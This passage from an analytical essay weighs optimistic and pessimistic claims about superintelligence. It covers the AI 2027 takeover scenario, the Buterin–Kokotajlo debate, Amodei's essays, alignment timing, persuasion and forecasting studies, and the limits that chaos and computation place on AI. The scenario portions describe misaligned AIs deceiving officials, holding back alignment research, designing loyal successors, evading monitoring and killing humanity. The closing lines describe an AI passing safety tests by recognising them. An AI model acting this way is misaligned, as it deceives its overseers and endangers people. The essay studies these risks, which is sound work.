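3. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they trust it with more and more.
4. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, arrange for a single new system called Consensus-1 to replace them both. The public takes this for a peace deal. People have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and poverty has ended.
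5. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that humans are in the way of its factories, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues avoid using unlimited capability to fill gaps in their plot. They write that the project would have lost much of its value if they had just said that the AI was intelligent enough to find a way to win. They also don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and they think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

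### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the AI 2027 scenario is lopsided. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he sets aside when superintelligence will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default, and objects that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. Yet an infographic in the scenario shows cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that a civilisation capable of this should be much harder to kill with a disease.

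His example of biological defence combines three measures. He supposes that cleaner indoor air cuts the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, that telling people at once that they are infected cuts it to a third of what remains, and that a mild boost to the immune system reduces it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these divide the spread by

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

Buterin says that this would cut transmission by "perhaps 10-20x", enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below, and the outbreak would stop growing, but with a 10-fold reduction each case would still lead to 1.2 to 1.8 more. These figures are also for natural diseases, not engineered ones.

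He accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He argues only that an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

Buterin expects attackers to have the advantage in software only for a while. An AI that is superb at finding security flaws helps whoever has it. If only attackers have it, they will find plenty of flaws, but once developers have it too, they can look for flaws before they release a program. The scenario includes vast numbers of superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. Buterin reasonably replies to anyone who thinks secure software is hopeless that if all those copies could not produce secure code for the systems that keep us alive, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario requires.

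He treats persuasion in the same way. One person arguing against a superintelligence would be badly outmatched, but a slightly weaker AI that was loyal to them could help by pointing out the tricks. If a few years decide everything, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have such a helper in time.

Buterin agrees that people in 2025 could not have put all this in place quickly. But he says that if the strongest AI in the scenario can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

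### Who would build the defences?

That argument needs a second-strongest AI that is on our side. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that the disaster ending doesn't contain one. He sees no contradiction between the cures and the massacre, because almost all the new technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from American and Chinese AIs pursuing misaligned goals. He imagines them buying up, merging with or crushing their competitors. Nobody in this ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can build the AI that the argument needs.

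The AI researcher Abram Demski makes the same point in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. The AIs could fail to invent a defence that would stop the takeover, or could produce a poor version of it. They would have no reason to hold back a cancer drug, because it would not protect people from the weapons the AIs plan to use.

This answers the charge of contradiction, since an AI could have the skills to protect people and use them to do harm instead. But it doesn't show that people would be defenceless, because some of Buterin's measures don't need a superintelligence. Companies already make air filters and germicidal lamps. To stop people from installing them, the AIs would need to keep people from wanting them or take control of the factories first.

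An AI that holds back inventions also risks being caught. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggests that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI to stop hiding things. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He compares the situation to AI companies' neglect of reforms that would limit their own power. Some outsiders find this neglect sinister and others find it unremarkable, so nothing happens. Davidson accepts that OpenBrain would probably not make the effort.

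The public in the scenario also has little reason to look for signs of danger, because its AIs have just cured most diseases. The cures therefore help the AIs more than the defence. They might help the defence if the AIs had to explain the underlying biology, which human scientists could then use for other purposes, but not if the AIs handed over only the finished medicine.

Demski's other reply is much weaker. He says a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any we can come up with, so finding flaws in one plan proves little. That is a fair warning against treating the biological attack as the only possibility. But a friendly superintelligence could also think of better defences than air filters and lamps. If we credit the attacker with methods that nobody can describe, we have to do the same for the defender, unless there is no friendly superintelligence.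 Demski gives a reason to think there won't be one, and that reason supports his conclusion on its own.

Kokotajlo concedes that events would probably be messier than the scenario's clean victory. He says he and his colleagues were trying to keep the story short and simple. He still thinks people would lose a messy war against an AI that their own government trusted.

### How many AIs, and how far apart?

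Alexander gives the clearest explanation of why the rest of the world changes so little at first. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he writes that skeptics usually imagine AI improving slowly along with the economy. In their view, slightly better AIs make factories and laboratories slightly better, which helps people build better AIs, so earlier AIs have already improved the world by the time a dangerous one arrives. In the AI 2027 scenario, AIs first improve other AIs, mostly by finding more efficient ways to use existing computers. This takes about a year and needs few new factories and no change in the law. The company keeps most of its new models to itself because it prefers to use its computers for research. The result is a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world.

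So the imbalance is a forecast based on reasons that an opponent can challenge. Alexander admits he is skeptical of a later step, in which the AIs automate the economy within about a year.

How much a lead matters depends on the speed of research. In the scenario, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. If that pace lasted, a rival six months behind would be 26 years behind at today's rate of research. Kokotajlo thinks that would probably be too much to make up. Davidson thinks the rival would be fine, because the AI also needs years to build physical resources. They are measuring different things, since an AI can be 26 years ahead in ideas without having 26 years' worth of robots. A rival that catches up while the leader is still building could interfere. The leader might also run out of easy discoveries, which would let others close the gap.

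Alexander doesn't expect freely available AI models to keep the leader in check. He wrote in 2025 that they were a year or two behind the best commercial models, which is about as long as the leap to superintelligence takes in *AI 2027*. By late 2026 the best of them were only months behind the strongest public models, but companies also had stronger unreleased ones. A lag of a few months could still be decisive at the pace *AI 2027* describes, but would matter much less if progress continued at an ordinary pace.

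Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one of them had an AI it could trust. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months, so the company with the safest AI would drop out of the race.

The number of AIs matters only if they are independent. Suppose that five companies are level with each other, and that each has a 30% chance of producing an AI that is truly on our side. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

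$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

If all five use the same methods and succeed or fail together, it stays at 30%. Amodei makes this objection to relying on a balance of power in his January 2026 essay on the risks. AI companies use broadly similar training techniques, which may fail in the same way everywhere, and many AI systems might derive from very few original models.

Five misaligned AIs with different goals might get in each other's way, but the researcher Lukas Finnveden expects them to cooperate, defeat humanity and divide what is left. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people, since it could expose the other AIs, and courts and contracts make people's promises easier to trust. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, answers that people could not tell whether a superintelligence intended to keep its side of the deal, and that it could rig any tool it gave them for checking.

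Here pessimists do give AIs a power that they withhold from people, because they expect AIs to make reliable bargains with each other but not with us. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at least explain the difference. Their two AIs jointly design a successor that will honour the agreement, and each watches the other being replaced, so neither has to trust the other's word. People could not check such a design for themselves. But the method requires the AIs to have solved alignment. Two misaligned AIs that had not solved it would have as much reason as we would to distrust their joint successor.

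By the end of the exchange, Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than they first seemed to. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agrees that people should not assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how many independent systems the AI industry will produce, how far apart those systems will be in capability, and whether any of them will be trustworthy. The answers don't depend on what a superintelligence could do in principle.

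If dominance by one AI is the main danger, an American company that races ahead of China to keep the world safe may be making it less safe. Buterin draws this conclusion and wants AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance. But he also wants superintelligence to come more slowly, and he does not favour speeding up the most advanced AI just because somebody will share it.

### Abundance for whom?

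Optimists often list what AI will achieve. Sam Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* predicts that "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" will eventually become commonplace. An AI that had discovered all of physics would presumably also know how to make very destructive weapons, but the essay's example of a downside is disruption to the labour market. Altman has warned elsewhere that AI could cause human extinction.

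The philosophical draft *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that people who make such promises rarely explain how superhuman ability would bring them about. The omission matters in practice because some enthusiasts want to speed up AI development now, despite its energy use, on the grounds that a superintelligence will repair the climate later. This may work out, but people asked to accept the risk will want to know how the repair would happen. Even a design for a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would not fix the climate by itself, since somebody would have to build the machines and persuade governments to pay for them.

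In the disaster scenario of *AI 2027*, most of what optimists hope for has come true by late 2029, before AI wipes out humanity. An optimist who predicted cures and an end to poverty and a pessimist who predicted extinction would both have been right about that world. If the same AI can do both, achievements such as cures are weak evidence of whether it will go on to do harm.

Promises to end scarcity have a related difficulty, because the AI that could fulfill them would also take away people's leverage over governments and companies. To make goods almost free, AI has to do nearly all the work that people do now. Amodei points out in his essay on the risks that democracy depends partly on the fact that the economy can't run without the population. Workers can strike and taxpayers can object. If machines do everything, a government or a company no longer needs them, and even a generous income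 lasts only as long as somebody chooses to pay it.

This problem remains even if alignment succeeds, because an aligned AI does what somebody intends, and the optimist has to say who that is. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project, power would then pass by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US government. He expects them to be too divided to impose a crushing dictatorship, but still describes the result as "technofeudalism".

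### One author on both sides

Amodei is a useful test of whether a writer can apply one estimate to benefits and risks, because he has written at length about each and gave both essays the same definition of powerful AI. Several of the abilities in his essay on the benefits return as threats in his essay on the risks:

| Ability | In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) |
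|---|---|---|
| Biology | Prevents or treats nearly all natural infectious disease | Could guide an unskilled person through making a biological weapon |
| Persuasion | Helps dissidents to undermine dictators | Could win most people over to whatever a dictator wants them to believe |
| Strategy | Advises poor countries on how to grow faster | Could advise a regime on how to seize power |
| Control of machines | Runs experiments with laboratory robots | Could take over existing robots or build new ones |

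Amodei was already considering AI's harmful uses before 2026. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health, because people fight each other and AI can help both sides. So when he describes what AI will be able to do, he doesn't reserve its powers for good uses.

The two essays differ more in how carefully he counts the obstacles. For biology, he estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He rejects a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and often depend on earlier ones. For a takeover, he says a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, meaning millions of copies of a powerful AI, would have "a fairly good shot" at controlling the world if it chose to.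 The main obstacle he considers is that the AI would have no body, and he answers that it could use robots. He doesn't say how long the robots would take to build, or how often the first attempts would fail.

Some of this difference is justified. He writes in the 2024 essay that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and these limits slow down a new medicine. A doctor has to test a drug, win approval for it and find patients who are willing to take it. A poisoner can skip all three. But cells don't grow faster for a hostile AI, and factories don't build themselves sooner, so the physical obstacles should appear in both calculations. (How tight those obstacles are is a separate matter.)

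In 2024 Amodei expected AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. In 2026 he wrote that we should have limited expectations of defences against a biological attack. Most of this difference is justified, because an attacker can study a vaccine and plan around it in a way that a natural disease can't. Amodei adds that a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment across a whole population. He hopes that future technology will shift the balance towards defence, and he is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep up.

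It also puts Amodei at odds with Buterin, who would install the air filters before any attack. Filters and lamps work even if nobody has identified the disease, so Amodei's point about slow organisation applies mainly to defences that begin after an outbreak. Both favour cleaner air, but they disagree about how many buildings would have it in time.

Both optimists and pessimists should also account for slow institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, to explain why governments may be too slow to deal with the dangers of AI. A government that slow would also be slow to approve cures developed with AI.

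*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and lists the loss of control over AI systems among its risks. It calls on companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can catch up. Someone who believed only in the cures would object that people would die while they waited, and if the danger were all they believed in, they would ask why Amodei wants to continue at all. His position makes sense only if the cures and the danger are both real, and if slowing down can put risk prevention in place before the dangerous capabilities arrive.

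### Will AI solve alignment before it can take control?

The most important thing an optimist can expect from AI is a solution to alignment. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and to use many copies of it to work out how to align a superintelligence. The plan relies on AI that is good enough to do the research but not yet good enough to seize control.

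In *AI 2027*, AI solves alignment in the ending where everyone dies. Agent-4 has to make sure that its successor shares its goals, which is the same problem that OpenBrain's researchers had with Agent-4, and it succeeds within a couple of months. The AIs could not safely attempt a coup then, because people could probably still switch them off. So the ability to solve alignment arrives before the ability to take over, as the optimist hopes, but Agent-4 keeps the solution for itself.

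The hopeful ending depends on people being able to see what the AIs are thinking and saying to each other. Alexander explains that in this ending the company makes its AIs reason and communicate in English, even though this makes them less capable. It then has older models, which are too simple to plot, read what the AIs write. The AIs never manage to coordinate against the company, and they invent good alignment techniques while people are still in charge.

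Speed causes trouble even if the AI is willing to help. Suppose that at the present pace alignment needs another $W$ years of research, and that AI able to take control is $D$ years away. AI then makes alignment research $a$ times as fast and the growth of capabilities $c$ times as fast. Alignment comes first if

$$\frac{W}{a} < \frac{D}{c}.$$

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research by the same factor, $a$ and $c$ cancel out, and the order is what it would have been without AI's help. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that alignment needs ten more years and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, dangerous AI arrives in six months and the alignment solution in a year. Optimists who say that AI will do the alignment research therefore also need it to help alignment more than capabilities, or need people to hold capabilities back. If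 people cut the capabilities speedup from tenfold to fivefold, dangerous AI and the solution would both arrive in a year.

AI may advance capabilities more than safety, because developers can check whether a program runs faster but have no comparable way to check whether a superintelligence would remain safe once it no longer depended on them.

Yudkowsky expects AI to become dangerous before it can solve alignment. His main reason is that alignment is so hard that an AI able to solve it would already be capable enough to be dangerous. We would have to trust that AI before it had given us a way to tell whether we could. He also doubts that we would recognise a correct solution. Experts on alignment have disagreed for years about which ideas are any good, and if they can't tell good proposals from bad ones, training an AI to satisfy them will teach it to write convincing proposals, whether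 or not they are right.

He has little faith that people would get the order right through foresight either. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he addresses those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. He asks them where he can find the AI that talks people out of delusions they developed by talking to chatbots, and why nobody built it beforehand. It is a good question, but the lack of such an AI shows that nobody gave this defence priority, not that nobody could have built it.

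The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the opposite answer in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 essay addressed to Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky's stories skip the weaker AIs that would come before one with overwhelming technology. In his view, by the time any AI could defeat humanity with molecular machines, others would already have transformed research or caused a disaster by more ordinary means. He also doesn't expect an AI to hide its abilities until it is ready, because developers keep training AIs to do impressive things, and this training would weed out those that held back.

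Christiano also thinks that checking research is usually much easier than producing it. A reader can often follow a proof she could never have found. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be a first time when a failure to align an AI would be fatal, but he thinks we can learn something from experiments before then. He is describing what will probably be possible, and people could still fail to do it.

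The years since then have supported Christiano's view that AI would reach useful stages before a dangerous one. AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei notes, and it reached that stage without first becoming able to overpower anyone. But this work also makes AI capabilities grow faster, which brings the dangerous stage nearer.

The fictional Agent-4 is a problem for Christiano's argument about training. It does most of what its developers ask superbly, but holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve alignment, and on capabilities research that would lead to its replacement. Training weeds out an AI that fails at tasks people can score, but has much less effect on one that leaves out an idea nobody else has thought of. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because a solution need not come from a single AI that we have to trust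 completely. People could give weaker AIs separate pieces of the work and check each piece. The disagreement is then about how much of alignment can be divided into pieces that people can check, and we can't infer that from how useful or dangerous AI is in general.

Alexander raises a smaller version of the same difficulty. If AIs invented a lie detector for AIs, alignment would become much easier, but we would have to decide whether to believe the AIs that had built and tested it. It would help to test the device on simpler systems whose lies we already knew about, though this wouldn't prove that it worked on its inventors.

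### Problems that can't wait for AI

An optimist might add that once alignment is solved, AI can take care of everything else. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examined this idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade and would help with many of the problems that followed. It may be sensible to leave those problems until AI can help. But some problems will arrive before then, and for others the chance to act will have passed.

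One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's main concerns is that a small group could use AI to seize power. Advanced AI might be very good at designing constitutions that prevent this, but a group that already controls the most advanced AI has no reason to ask for one. Agreements about who may claim resources in space also need to be made early, because countries are more likely to accept fair rules while none of them knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the question of how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. People could create a great many of these beings, and companies could come to depend on their work, before anyone asks an AI what the beings are owed.

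Their argument holds even if AI is as brilliant and well-meaning as any optimist hopes, because it could still arrive too late for these purposes. So an optimist who says that AI will solve a problem has to say both when the AI will be able to help and when the problem has to be solved. A late solution to Alzheimer's disease is tragic for the people who died waiting but still helps everyone after them, whereas after a seizure of power, the people who most need a solution may no longer be able to use it.

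## What limits would apply to a superintelligence?

However intelligent an AI is, it has to get information from instruments, run calculations on physical computers and wait for experiments to finish. Each of these limits what it can do, and some of the limits can be calculated. A limit may be just above human ability or far above it, which greatly affects what people should hope for or fear.

### Twelve bounces

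In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow exponentially, so nearly identical starts soon lead to quite different results. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated this effect for a ball bouncing between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two is at least 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible. Heninger leaves out friction and the slope of the table, so simple geometry determines the ball's path.

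Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny sideways distance $e$.

1. The disk is round, so the intended path and the actual path meet it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways. The difference in angle is at least $e/R$.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so turning the surface turns the ball's new path by twice as much. The two paths now diverge by an angle of at least $2e/R$.
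3. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least $2Le/R$ apart. With Heninger's measurements, that is $5e$.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and after $N$ bounces it is at least

$$5^N e.$$

An initial error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 244 million over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk could miss it altogether. Even a superintelligence could not do much better by placing the ball more precisely, because quantum mechanics would then make the ball's speed less certain.

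Better equipment also has a limited effect. With a launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, the player loses track of the ball after five bounces. Making the launcher 100,000 times as accurate adds only seven more bounces.

The weather is chaotic too, so nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour occurs in people at every scale, from molecules to societies. You can predict fairly safely that a colleague will come to work on Monday, but a plan that depends on exactly what a particular minister will say in a meeting next spring may be beyond any intelligence.

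### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They rarely try to predict a long run of bounces. Heninger describes this as avoiding the parts of the table where skill helps little. But it also shows how an agent can do very well in a game it can't predict.

Some chaotic systems can even be controlled. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, which swings unpredictably when left alone. A rapid vibration will hold it upright without anyone having to predict how it would otherwise have moved.

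Heninger's game would be easy for a player who could touch the ball after every bounce. If the player corrected the ball's position to within a millimetre each time, the error would grow to roughly 5 mm by the next disk, and the player would then reduce it to a millimetre again. This could continue for as long as the player liked, so millimetre accuracy with constant correction would keep the ball in play longer than atomic accuracy without correction.

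So chaos limits an agent that has to plan everything in advance much more than one that can watch and adjust. A pessimist who imagines a plot unfolding over years exactly as the AI foresaw, through the reactions of thousands of people, is assuming a far harder prediction than 12 bounces. An AI that corrected its plan along the way would avoid that problem, but it would need continuous access to cameras, accounts and machines, and people might notice. People, unlike pendulums, also push back. The same goes for an optimist who expects an AI to calculate the right economic policy for the next 20 years. Adjusting the policy every month is more realistic, but the government would have to be willing to keep doing it.

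*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. Anyone who claims that chaos would keep a superintelligence near our level has to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. That is hard to believe of biology, and a recent discovery suggests that it isn't true even of some of the most closely studied problems in computer science.

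### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems have a definite answer that no known method finds quickly. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, so a list twice as long takes four times as much work. Finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map with $n$ places takes about $n^3$ steps. After decades without a substantially faster method for either problem, computer scientists adopted the working assumption that none exists and used it to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

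*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest routes. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

In practice this saves almost nothing. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the work by a factor of

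$$(10^9)^{0.0008} \approx 1.017,$$

or less than 2%, and that ignores the extra overhead of a more complicated method. To halve the work, you would need a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Still, the discovery shows that computational hardness is a less secure limit than the one on pinball. The 12-bounce limit follows from physics, whereas the main reason to believe the 3SUM assumption was that people had tried and failed to beat $n^2$. Researchers had proved that 3SUM takes about $n^2$ steps if a program may use only certain simple operations. Those proofs are still correct, but the new algorithm uses other operations. It converts the problem into counting triangles in a network, which it does by multiplying large tables of numbers.

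An AI found the new algorithm some 40 years after its main ingredients were published in the early 1980s. The usual fast methods for multiplying tables of numbers work out every entry of the result, even if you want only a few. The new algorithm skips the steps in one such method that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea earlier with different ingredients, but it hadn't worked.

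Several limits of this kind can also be disproved at once. Computer scientists had shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into various others, to argue that those were just as hard. Each conversion also lets an algorithm for one problem solve another, so one fast algorithm now speeds up a whole family of problems.

Other barriers have not been overcome. Suppose you have $n$ switches and a list of conditions on how to set them, and you want to know whether any combination satisfies every condition. No known method is reliably much faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations, though nobody has proved that a better method is impossible. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches.

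Even where such a barrier is real, it applies to finding exact answers in the worst cases. A delivery company needs a good route for its vans, not the shortest possible one, and a good solution would usually also be enough for an AI planning a new drug or an attack on a power grid. Encryption is an important exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard in the typical case.

### How much does more intelligence add?

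An AI that has found the best method still needs data to apply it to. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lists four things that determine how well a machine predicts: how accurately it draws conclusions from evidence, how fast it does so, what it assumed to begin with, and what data it has. By rewriting its own code, a machine can improve its accuracy and speed, but only until its reasoning is perfect and its hardware is running at full capacity. It can't choose better starting assumptions without evidence, which has to come from outside the machine.

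Benthall uses this to challenge the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence $I$ as the effort put into improvement, $O$, divided by the difficulty of improving, $R$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

If a more intelligent machine can put proportionally more effort into improving itself and the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. But the easy improvements may come first, and if difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is steady rather than explosive. Benthall concludes that concern about superintelligence is misplaced, which is more than the argument supports. The argument applies only to a machine that improves by changing its code, while AI companies keep buying computers and collecting data. Steady growth could also take a machine far beyond human intelligence,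 though more slowly.

Amodei frames the general question as one of marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much an extra unit of intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. The limits he lists include slow experiments, chaos, human constraints such as legislation, missing data, and the laws of physics. For example, particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy however intelligent the computer's designer is.

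The effect of waiting is easy to underestimate. Take an invented project that needs four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it in

$$\frac{4}{100} + 6 = 6.04 \text{ years}.$$

Infinitely fast thinking would save only another two weeks. For the project to go ten times as fast, the waiting would have to shrink from six years to less than one. Amodei expects roughly a tenfold speed-up in biology, so he must think AI can shorten the waiting as well.

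He gives some reasons to think so. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Slow-growing cells don't explain that delay. The same few researchers tend to make the major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AIs could work on them at the same time. In the longer run an AI might replace some animal experiments with work on cells in a dish, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator.

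A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that a bottleneck has no way round it when AIs could put many times more intellectual labour into any topic than civilisation has. Nobody can be confident of that, which is a reason to be unsure whether the wait will be six years or one, but it doesn't justify assuming there will be no wait. An AI that has to build robots before it can do without people would also have to estimate how long it would have to wait.

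### How persuasive can an AI be?

An AI that could talk anybody into anything would have less need for robots. Researchers have measured persuasion fairly well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions about 1.6 points further. If that trend continued, 10,000 times as much would add only about 6.4 points.

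Training after that first stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining everything that worked would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Effects of that size could swing an election, but they fall far short of mind control. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

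Two studies compared AI with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives an average effect of 0.203 points on its own scale for chatbots and 0.135 for a human advocate, but the human appeared in a video of a minute or less while the chatbots held a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where both sides argued by text. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further, and none of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

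The AI's advantage seems to come more from speed and quantity than from finding arguments people can't resist. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

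Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in one experiment. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be getting people to talk to the AI, since their participants were paid to.

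How much these limits matter depends on how many people an AI has to persuade. Suppose it needs just one of 100 technicians to break a rule, and has a 2% chance with each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gives in is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

An AI trying to win a country over to a carbon tax must persuade a majority and keep them persuaded until the vote. Weak persuasion could be enough to win the majority but useless for keeping it. Many honest aims require persuading only one person, such as a donor willing to pay for a clinic, and anyone trying to hold on to power for years needs lasting support.

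### Ten forecasters and ten bots

To plan ahead, an AI also has to judge what is likely to happen. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A typical question, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a statistical tie. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

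The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at prediction. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says AI has not matched them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

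If the tie is real, the professionals may already have been close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, in which case the bots will stay roughly level with them. Or the bots may have reached the human level on their way past it. Their rapid improvement since spring 2025 fits both explanations, and so does the very small change between the last two seasons. A few more seasons should help show which explanation is right. Either answer would be more useful than assuming that a superintelligence can foresee everything, or that it can foresee no more than we do.

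### Limited, but still ahead

Limits on intelligence don't by themselves make superintelligence impossible. An essay in The Intrinsic Perspective argues that they do, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no single method is best at every possible problem. The essay compares a superintelligence to an animal that is fitter than every other animal in every environment. A reader replied that the theorems haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of things, and that machines can go very fast by human standards even though the speed of light limits them.

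A limit tells us little until we know where it lies, and even a small lead can decide a contest. An investor who wins 52% of even bets can hardly predict any one of them, but has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. An AI only slightly better than us at forecasting, persuading and finding flaws in software might beat us in the same way if it could try often enough and survive its losses, unless people had AIs of their own to help them.

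Some tasks, though, require more than being better than humans. To shrink a tumour, an AI that knows more than any doctor would still need a treatment that works. The pessimist's story has fixed requirements of this kind too. An AI that wanted to do without people would need power stations that run without them, and it couldn't get those just by out-arguing every politician.

Anyone who relies on a limit to AI capability has to apply it to both hopes and fears. If chaos would prevent an AI from planning a takeover years ahead, it would also prevent one from planning our prosperity that far ahead. If a hostile AI can cope with surprises by watching and adjusting, so can a friendly one. An optimist who assumes that an AI could find a cure sooner by replacing years of laboratory work with a simulation has to assume that it could develop a weapon sooner in the same way.

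## If an AI could deceive us perfectly, could any evidence show that it is safe?

Developers could test whether an AI is safe by keeping it in a closed environment and putting it in realistic situations, then release it only after it had behaved well in a great many of them. Engineers test bridges in much the same way, by loading them and watching what happens, but an AI, unlike a bridge, might recognise the test and behave well in order to pass it.

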